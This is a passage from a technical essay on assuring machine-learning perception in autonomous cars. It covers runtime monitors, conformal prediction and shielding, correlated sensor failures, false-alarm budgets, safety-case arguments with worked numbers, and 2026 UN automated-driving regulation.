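Another test used a new scenario in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in varying light and weather, the average warning was 7.54 seconds and there were no false alarms. But in the run described in detail, the deer then left the radar's field of view. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their reports agreed and the alarm stopped while the deer was still ahead.

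The probabilistic model handles this case badly because it treats each failure as a separate chance for the test to detect a fault. If the test has a 90% chance of detecting either failure alone, the model gives it a 99% chance when both occur. But when two sensors miss the same deer, their outputs agree and the test passes. The monitor then counts that agreement as strong evidence against the failure that is happening.

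### Checking the assumptions behind the design

The monitor that Păsăreanu and colleagues suggested for taxiing can't check the fuller version of their weakest assumption, because that version depends on the aeroplane's true position, which the system doesn't know. The version that refers only to the network's reports is stricter, because it must exclude every sequence of reports that could lead to a violation. It can still be used for taxiing, where the reports determine the steering commands and the commands largely determine where the aeroplane goes.

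A monitor that excluded every potentially unsafe sequence would be useless at the crossing. The car's actions don't determine whether a pedestrian is there, so 30 reports of an empty crossing could always be 30 misses, and the monitor would stop the car at every crossing.

Other assumptions are easier to check. The timing budget assumes 10 frames a second, a detection range of 60 m and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s². The monitor can read the frame rate from the time stamps. It can estimate the detection range from the distance at which the classifier first detects road signs that are on the car's map, and the available grip from wheel slip. If an assumption fails, the same formula gives a new speed limit. With a range of 40 m, the car must slow from 54 to about 39 km/h to keep its 24 frames for confirmation. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 5 m/s², it must slow to about 49 km/h.

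### Sets of labels instead of single labels

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, written 1 − α. For a classifier that scores each label between 0 and 1, a common version works like this:

1. Take n labelled images that played no part in training. For each, calculate 1 minus the score of the true label. High values mean that the classifier did badly.
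2. Sort the values and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 images and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest. It becomes the cutoff.
3. For a new image, include every label for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7, and the classifier scores an image at 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "litter bin" and 0.10 for "nothing". The set is then {pedestrian, litter bin}.

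The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that all orderings of the 100 images are equally likely. The new image's value is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it falls within the cutoff at least 95% of the time. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the classifier works.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all images, which is a weakness for safety. In the invented confusion matrix, 1,000 of the 11,000 frames contain a pedestrian. The guarantee allows 550 sets to omit the true label, and all 550 could belong to frames with a pedestrian, giving a miss rate of 55% for those frames. The team can prevent this by calculating a separate cutoff for each true class. The guarantee also applies to one image at a time, so if errors are independent, the chance that all 30 sets in an encounter contain the true label is only 21%.

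### Permitting only actions that are safe for every label

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses these sets to restrict what the system may do. Assuming perfect perception, the method first calculates, for each state and action, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. It permits the action in that state if this probability is at most λ. During operation, the shield allows only actions that are permitted in every state in the predicted set. At the crossing, a car with the set {pedestrian, litter bin} would have to brake, because driving on is unsafe if the object is a pedestrian.

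The researchers proved a bound for a system with perfect perception that starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

This is a weak bound over long periods. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in their experiments, it reaches 96% after 30 steps.

For imperfect perception, they would like to guarantee that each permitted action meets the limit λ with probability at least 1 − α, but they leave this and any bound on the whole journey to future work. The obstacle is that the shield breaks exchangeability. By changing what the system does, it changes where the system goes and what its camera records, so the new images no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration images. They suggest collecting new calibration images with the shield in place and repeating the process, but have not shown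 that this works.

The shield was tested on a simulated taxiing task, using 5,500 images from a small robot. For journeys of up to 30 steps, the shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that assumes perfect perception. With 95% sets, the system also completed more of its journeys in some settings. With 99% or 99.5% sets, it often got stuck because no action was safe for every state in the set. Part of the reduction in failures therefore came from journeys that ended early.

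A car can get stuck in the same way. When the set is {pedestrian, nothing} and a lorry is following closely, driving on is unsafe if there is a pedestrian, and braking hard is unsafe if there is nothing there.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid the problem with changed routes by estimating error rates separately for each true state, because visiting a state more often doesn't change the error rate in that state. They calculate a confidence interval for each rate, and the shield keeps every belief compatible with the intervals and the reports so far. It permits an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under all of these beliefs.

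Their worked example fits the crossing. Suppose the probability that the crossing is clear is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the classifier reports "clear". It makes this report in 70% to 90% of frames when the crossing is clear and in 20% to 40% when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability that the crossing is clear is now

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. If β is 0.6, the shield doesn't yet permit the car to drive on, although a calculation with the middle values would give 0.73.

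If the intervals contain the true error rates, every permitted action meets the limit β. In four simulated tasks, this shield and its variants improved safety over earlier methods, but the version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models. Bursts are a problem here too, because the calculation treats reports as independent given the state. If a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next 90% likely, an interval of 4% to 6% for the miss rate is wrong in that next frame.

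### Correcting the perception output

Miao, Darir and Mitra, in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, leave the controller as it is and change the information it receives. During design, they record what the perception software reports in many known situations and train a neural network to map each report to a range of true states that could have led to it. During operation, a correction module picks the riskiest of these states from which the controller can still stay safe and passes it to the controller. If the software reports a car 30 m ahead in fog, and the true distance could be from 26 to 33 m, the controller receives 26 m.

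They prove that the car stays in its safe region under three conditions:

- The controller keeps the car safe when perception is perfect.
- The range always contains the true state.
- Any control action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The last condition plausibly holds for the distance to the car ahead, because braking hard enough for 26 m is also enough for 33 m. It is much harder to satisfy for steering. If the car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge takes it towards the other.

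Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on 54 combinations of road shape, weather and controller. Without the correction, the car left its lane or hit the car ahead in all 45 combinations with fog or rain. With it, the car was safe in 33 of them, and took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. The researchers attribute the remaining 12 failures to ranges that didn't contain the true state.

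The controller also seems to matter, since the correction prevented all 15 failures with one controller but only 6 of 15 with another in the same weather and on the same roads. On new test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the exceptions were independent, 94% of 30-report sequences would include at least one, so the proof would rarely cover a whole encounter. The 33 successes are good experimental evidence, but the theorem probably doesn't explain all of them.

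### The monitor's own misses and false alarms

A monitor classifies reports as right or wrong, so it has a confusion matrix of its own. If the team knows the matrix, it can estimate the classifier's error rate from the number of alarms. Let d be the share of errors that cause an alarm, f the share of correct reports that do, and a the overall alarm rate. Then the error rate e satisfies

a = d × e + f × (1 − e), so e = (a − f) / (d − f)

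With d = 80%, f = 2% and an alarm rate of 6%, the classifier is wrong in about 5% of frames. This estimate is sensitive to f. If rain has raised f to 4% without anyone noticing, the true error rate is only 2.6%.

A monitor can score well on individual frames and still perform poorly over a complete drive. Guerin and colleagues measure how much danger a monitor removes, how much remains, and how much the monitor reduces the system's ability to carry out its mission (availability). They simulated a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, with a monitor that stopped the car if the image had low contrast or an object appeared implausibly. The monitor caught 76% of the detector's errors on individual frames and raised false alarms on about 9% of correct frames. Over complete drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%.

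The loss is so large because each drive lasted up to 220 frames and ended at the first alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the first false alarm comes after about 12 frames on average if false alarms are independent from frame to frame. For this reason, the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends testing monitors within the complete system. In simulation, a team can run the same drive with and without the monitor and count the accidents it prevents and the unnecessary interventions it causes.

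False alarms can also be dangerous. When Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for emergency drone landings, it rejected 80% of the unsafe sites that the main software proposed, but it removed only about a third of the danger because it also rejected safe sites when there was no good alternative.

### When false alarms use up the replanning allowance

Suppose the stability criterion allows at most four plan changes in any 30 seconds, or 300 frames. Braking for a pedestrian and then driving on takes two changes. A false alarm that makes the car brake and then resume also takes two, so a 30-second period with one pedestrian stop has room for only one false alarm.

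*Safe Perception* (2022) proposes a monitor that looks for objects the main perception software has missed, with targets of a miss rate below 0.2% and a false-alarm rate below 2%. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per frame, the monitor would raise six false alarms in 30 seconds and cause about 12 plan changes, three times the allowance. To keep the chance of two or more false alarms in 30 seconds to about 1%, the rate would have to be 0.05% per frame, one-fortieth of the 2% target.

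Waiting for two alarms in a row before acting would filter out enough false alarms if they were independent, but it would hardly help if they came in bursts, as they may in fog. Responding in a way that doesn't change the plan is often better.

When the number of plan changes exceeds the limit, the monitor should report a fault and the car should keep to the more cautious plan. The car must never enforce the limit by blocking further changes, because if false alarms had already brought the count to the limit, it would drive on towards a real pedestrian.

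### When the monitor and the classifier fail together

Suppose the classifier causes the car to miss a pedestrian on one occupied approach in 1,000, and the monitor fails to raise an alarm for 1% of the faults that the team injects in testing. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that both fail on one approach in 100,000. The correct calculation is

P(both fail) = P(classifier fails) × P(no alarm, given that the classifier fails)

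The second probability has to come from the classifier's real failures. Say 40% of these happen in low sun, and the monitor uses the same camera and misses 80% of them. If it misses 1% of the rest, both fail with probability

0.001 × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00033

or about one approach in 3,100. This is 33 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. Making the monitor perfect in all other conditions would hardly change the result, because nearly all the remaining failures are in low sun. A radar would help far more, even one with a miss rate of 10%, provided that its misses had nothing to do with the sun. Two neural networks trained on similar images are a poor combination, since they may well give the same wrong label.

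### What each alarm should trigger

Antonante and colleagues leave the response to an alarm to the system's designers. The shielding researchers suggest that a stuck system might take another reading, go straight, halt or alert a human operator, but they don't study these options. The right choice depends on how long the problem is likely to last and how much time is left:

| Alarm | First response | If it continues |
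|---|---|---|
| One unusable or unfamiliar image | Take another reading and leave the belief unchanged | Slow down |
| Sensors disagree about whether someone is there | Widen the belief to include a pedestrian | Slow down until another sensor or a closer view settles it |
| The class keeps changing | Keep all the plausible classes and the position history | Plan for the most dangerous one |
| Detection range or grip is lower than assumed | Slow to the speed at which the calculation still holds | Leave the route or stop |
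| No action is safe for every label | Slow gently to gain time | Fallback |
| A sensor or the monitor itself stops working | Fallback | Remain stopped until someone has checked the car |

Repeating a reading, as the TaxiNet guard does, takes 0.1 seconds and doesn't count as a change of plan, but the number of attempts needs a limit.

A system can widen its belief without changing its plan if the plan is also safe in the worse case. For example, a car's belief may gain what Rakow calls an alternative reality, in which a pedestrian is waiting. If the car is still 60 m away, it can safely continue for a moment whether or not a pedestrian is waiting. As it approaches the last moment to brake in time, only braking remains safe in both cases, so the plan has to change.

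Slowing down after an alarm gives the car more frames before it must brake fully. If the alarm comes 40 m from the crossing and the car stays at 15 m/s, it has 16 frames. If it slows to 10 m/s at a gentle 3 m/s², it has 29. Braking this gently will hardly bother the passengers if the alarm turns out to be false.

A fallback is what the system does when it can no longer rely on its beliefs, and it has to be safe where the car is. Stopping before a crossing is usually safe, but stopping in a freeway lane or on railway tracks isn't. The car also has to begin its fallback early enough. If the monitor takes five frames to raise an alarm, that leaves 19 of the 24 frames available for confirmation.

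An alarm also needs a rule for ending. In the deer scenario, the alarm stopped because the radar lost the deer, which might have led a car that had slowed down to speed up again. The alarm should end only when a working sensor with a clear view shows that the road is empty, or when the car has passed the place where the danger was.

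## Using the criteria in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It splits a claim about the whole system into smaller claims that can each be supported directly. The two criteria belong in the middle of this argument. Nobody can test "the car does not hit pedestrians at crossings" as it stands, and an assessor cannot work out from a 10% miss rate alone how often the car will hit someone. An error budget and a deadline connect the miss rate to the claim about the whole car.

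### An argument for the crossing

The operator's goal is at most one failure to stop in a million approaches to an occupied crossing. The car approaches at 15 m/s and takes a majority vote over the 24 frames its timing budget allows, so it can tolerate 11 misses. Suppose it also has a separate emergency brake that uses only radar.

| Claim | Evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car fails to stop on at most one occupied approach in a million | Claims 2 to 8 | Whether that rate is acceptable |
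| 2. The team has found every way the car could hit someone at a crossing | Hazard analysis | Whether the list is complete |
| 3. The car can stop if it decides to brake within 24 frames | Braking tests and measured processing times | Whether the tests cover the worst brakes and roads |
| 4. With at most 11 misses in those frames, it decides to brake | Proof from the voting rule | Nothing, if the code follows the rule |
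| 5. More than 11 misses occur on at most one approach in 10,000 | 29,956 recorded approaches without a failure | Whether the approaches are independent and typical |
| 6. When they do occur, the radar brake stops the car 99 times in 100 | Staged tests | Whether staged failures resemble real ones |
| 7. Once braking, the car continues until it has stopped | Tests with misses inserted during braking | How long a burst to allow for |
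| 8. If the frame rate, detection range or grip falls below the assumed value, the monitor slows the car | Tests with injected faults | Whether anything else can invalidate the calculation |

The figures in claims 5 and 6 multiply to one in a million, which uses up the whole allowance. A real team would have to keep some of it for worn brakes and the other failures in the table.

The stability criterion's deadline is part of claim 3. Its limit on plan changes belongs in an argument about a different hazard, rear-end collisions caused by unnecessary braking. That argument would have its own limits, such as unnecessary braking on at most 1% of empty approaches.

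Claim 6 is the hardest to test. To show with 95% confidence that the radar brake works 99 times in 100, the team needs 299 approaches on which the classifier exceeded its budget and the radar brake succeeded every time. If the classifier exceeds its budget once in 10,000 approaches, collecting 299 cases takes about 3 million approaches, which would be enough to test claim 1 directly. Splitting the claim therefore saves no road testing unless the team accepts staged failures, or reasoning about how radar works, in place of real cases. The factor of 100 that the radar brake contributes to this argument depends on the judgement that such evidence is good enough.

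Writing the argument down also shows the team what to recheck after an update. If a new planner takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2, the car has 22 frames left and can tolerate only 10 misses. The team then has to rescore its recordings against the stricter budget, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

### From a crash rate to a miss rate

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that existing safety cases left out this middle part of the argument, and developed a general template for it in *The missing link*. One published safety case template gives "at most 89 crashes per million miles" as an example claim about the vehicle and "correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images" as one about the detector, but doesn't explain how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

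Their template starts from a hazard and identifies the sequences of perception errors that could cause it. It then bounds the probability that any given frame ends in such a crash:

crash bound = P(crash, given the errors) × P(errors, given the situation) × P(situation)

Only the middle factor depends much on the detector. Engineers split this factor by conditions that make errors more likely, such as rain or crowds, and calculate the permitted miss rate for each. The resulting score includes only dangerous errors. After retraining the detector, a team can keep the test sets and the structure of the argument, and recalculate the numbers.

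The worked example is the stopped-car scenario mentioned earlier, in which the tracker drops the car ahead after 9 consecutive misses and another 5 frames without braking can cause a crash. Salay and colleagues therefore treat any approach with at least 14 misses as dangerous. From 40 km/h, a car that brakes comfortably takes up to 55 frames to stop. They tested a lidar detector on individual frames from KITTI and assumed that misses are independent:

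| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper limit used | Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

Weighting each row by how common such scenes are gives about 1 in 10,000. The calculation conservatively assumes that every such sequence causes a crash, and that the car meets this situation at every intersection, or once per 500 m. The final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which at 36,000 frames an hour allows one crash every 126 hours from this hazard alone. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, but it is too high to justify putting the car on the road.

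Crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of the bound because the sample of them is small, even though they make up about 4% of the total and had the lower measured miss rate. The small sample also makes the published 11.0% limit on their miss rate too optimistic. At a 4.5% miss rate, the 67 crowded frames contain only 3 misses, too few for the approximation used to calculate that limit. An exact calculation at the same confidence level gives about 15%, which raises the probability of a dangerous sequence in a crowded scene from 0.2% to 3.6% and the final bound about 16-fold. If the test included as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the measured miss rate stayed the same, the bound would fall to about a ninth of the published figure.

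More data of this kind can't justify the assumption of independence. Salay and colleagues accept that the assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector keeps missing one stopped car in 1,000, the probability of a dangerous sequence is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times their result. They suggest a separate formula for unusual cars, but to use it the team would need to know how common those cars are.

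The template also needs an allowance for hazards that nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues mention, as a possible basis, a catalogue of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes in the US, which would leave 0.6% for unlisted hazards. But people caused those crashes, and software seems able to fail in ways that few human drivers do, as when the cars stopped correctly for school buses and then drove on.

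### What regulators and standards ask for

Regulators increasingly expect an argument of this kind. On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving systems (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A companion UN Regulation, for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations notice dated July 30, 2026, it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it cannot be adopted before the end of January 2027.

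The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) both require manufacturers to submit a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The approval authority reviews it under the UN Regulation, but a designated assessor may do so under the GTR, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

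The January 2026 draft has no limit on misclassification. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task, but sets no quantitative performance requirements. The manufacturer must therefore propose and defend values for m, k and the deadline. The word "relevant" allows the manufacturer to distinguish harmful from harmless confusions, provided it can justify its list.

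The draft is more specific about vehicles in service. Manufacturers must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report these to the authorities, and use what they learn to revise the hazard analysis. The vehicles must also record safety data in a standard format. An assessor could ask for those records to include the time left at each change of plan, which would provide evidence about the stability criterion from every car in the fleet.

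The global regulation's legal effect varies by country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that, under the 1998 agreement behind the regulation, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting the text and to notify the UN if it can't. Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't copy the regulation into law, though it may still influence what American regulators consider good evidence. China told the drafting group that its national rules build on the draft and add more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, already sets binding EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Approval in one place therefore doesn't guarantee approval elsewhere, and a manufacturer may need several versions of its safety case.

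Industry standards help with different parts of the argument. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working classifier missing a pedestrian, so it is most useful for claim 2. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For claim 5, an indicator could be the number of confirmed pedestrians with more than 11 earlier misses in the log. If this number exceeds what the claim predicts, the claim is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

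### How far statistics can carry the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025) that testing alone can't justify confidence in a system whose failures must be extremely rare. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without one is only about even. Airliners need a catastrophic failure rate no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, and showing this by observation would take around 115,000 years of operation.

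Whether driverless cars need such a low rate depends on what the public will accept. American drivers have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby think the target for driverless cars could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better. They quote a former head of Volkswagen who said it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even a tenth of Germany's road deaths. At an average of 30 mph, a hundredfold improvement means about 3 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, close to the figure for airliners.

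The target makes a huge difference to what a fleet can show. Suppose 3,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day, or 110 million miles a year in total. Starting from the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles used earlier, the fleet needs this long without a death to support each target with 95% confidence:

| Target | Miles without a death | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The human rate | 275 million | 2.5 years |
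| 10 times better | 2.75 billion | 25 years |
| 100 times better | 27.5 billion | 250 years |

There is still a good case for relying heavily on operating data. Crashes that cause injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes less time to compare the cars with human drivers on injuries than on deaths. Operating data also contain the real mix of weather, roads and pedestrians, which a test team has to guess. They include failures that no hazard analysis listed, which the argument for the crossing necessarily leaves out. The earlier fleet of 1,000 cars would need only 150 days for the crossing goal itself.

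However, the software would have to stay the same for those 150 days, and pedestrians would bear the risk if the claim were false. Minor crashes are also an uncertain guide to fatal ones. A car that brakes very cautiously might almost never have minor crashes but still fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

Bloomfield and Rushby want operating data to build on confidence that comes from understanding the design. If engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then after n hours without a failure it will probably run for another 10n hours without one. An operator can therefore begin with a small fleet for one year, use that year's record to justify the next, and so on. Philip Koopman objects to this approach when it depends only on tests and accumulated experience, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it if there is justified confidence at the start. They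 agree with him that early users face a higher risk.

Most of the confidence in this calculation comes from the starting assumption. Under the least favourable failure rate for a faulty system, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is 3.6% after the test, and it would be no more than 5% without any testing. If the engineers start out only 50% confident that the system is free of faults, the chance after the same test is 40%.

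A team can't justify 95% for a neural network, because a classifier with a measurable miss rate has faults by definition. The team could start from the weaker claim that the rate of dangerous failures is below some limit, as in the conservative Bayesian method described earlier, but would then have to justify that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the safety case should rely as little as possible on the network. They want conventionally engineered guards, which engineers can understand and verify, to take over when it fails. They compare this to a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a simpler, thoroughly verified system can shut it down. The limitation system is there to make shutdowns rare, so it doesn't need to be perfect.

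The radar brake in claim 6 is a guard of this kind, and its weaknesses are typical. It can't tell a pedestrian from a signpost well enough to brake gently and early, so it brakes late and abruptly. It also covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways ones at intersections. Guards with better perception would need machine learning, and the team would then have to justify trusting that too. Using several different networks usually improves reliability, but no feasible amount of testing can show that they fail independently, since some scenes are hard for all of them.

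Besides adding data, operating experience lets the team find and repair faults. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Bishop in which doing so makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. That supports monitoring every near miss, although the team still has to check that each repair has worked.

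The dispute is partly about the target and partly about what may count as evidence before the cars have driven any miles. Driving data from a large fleet can show that its cars are about as safe as human drivers. A claim that they are 100 times safer has to rest mainly on the design, and the methods for supporting such a claim are still incomplete for learned perception. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) trace the gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the assurance argument itself in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They propose extensions to conventional methods, but expect even a combination of them to close the gaps only partly. For the crossing, this is a reason to keep the right-hand column of the table in the published safety case, so that an assessor can challenge each judgement separately.

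### When there are no class labels

Some driving models map camera images directly to a planned path, or to steering and braking, without reporting any objects. Such a model has no confusion matrix, and an engineer can't count how many of 24 frames it got wrong. Most of the criteria still apply, because they concern what the car does:

| Part of the criteria | With class labels | Without class labels |
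|---|---|---|
| Failures per encounter | Compare the car's behaviour with the ground truth | The same |
| Deadline | Find the frame in which the plan changes to braking | Find the frame in which the planned path first ends before the crossing |
| Limit on plan changes | Count changes of manoeuvre | Count changes of path above a set size, or releases of the brake |
| Error budget | Count wrong reports | Hide the pedestrian in some frames and check that the car still stops |

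The last row needs a simulator, so that the car's response can affect the following frames. There are 2,496,144 ways to choose 11 frames out of 24, too many to test on every approach. The 14 choices in which the frames are consecutive are a sensible start, since real misses tend to come in bursts. The test is still weaker than a count of real errors, because it shows how the model behaves when the pedestrian is absent from the image, and in a real miss she may be in plain view.

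The greatest loss is that failures become harder to diagnose. If the car drives over an occupied crossing, the team can't easily tell whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and chose badly, and the two need different repairs. A developer can train the network to produce an extra output that lists the objects around the car. The team can then compute a confusion matrix again, but the car may not use that output to drive. If the output reports an empty crossing and the car still brakes for the pedestrian, the car isn't acting on the output. The output is then not the car's belief, and an error budget for it wouldn't constrain the driving. The team should measure how often the output and the car's motion disagree before including the output in the safety case. The same check would suit DriveMind's written beliefs.

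Another option is to leave the driving model unexplained and have a separate checker veto unsafe paths. The checker needs only simple beliefs. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a safety layer might detect objects without classifying them and surround each with a cautious margin. The confusion matrix then has two classes, "something there" and "nothing there". The error budget, the deadline and the 24 frames apply to the checker. It would treat the flower pot and the litter bin alike, as Rakow's example allows, but it would also have to avoid braking for every cardboard box.

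The checker needs its own perception for this to work. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that several published safety layers, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, check the car's actions against the same model of the surroundings that the main system uses. If the main system misses a pedestrian, the checker will miss her too and approve a path that hits her.
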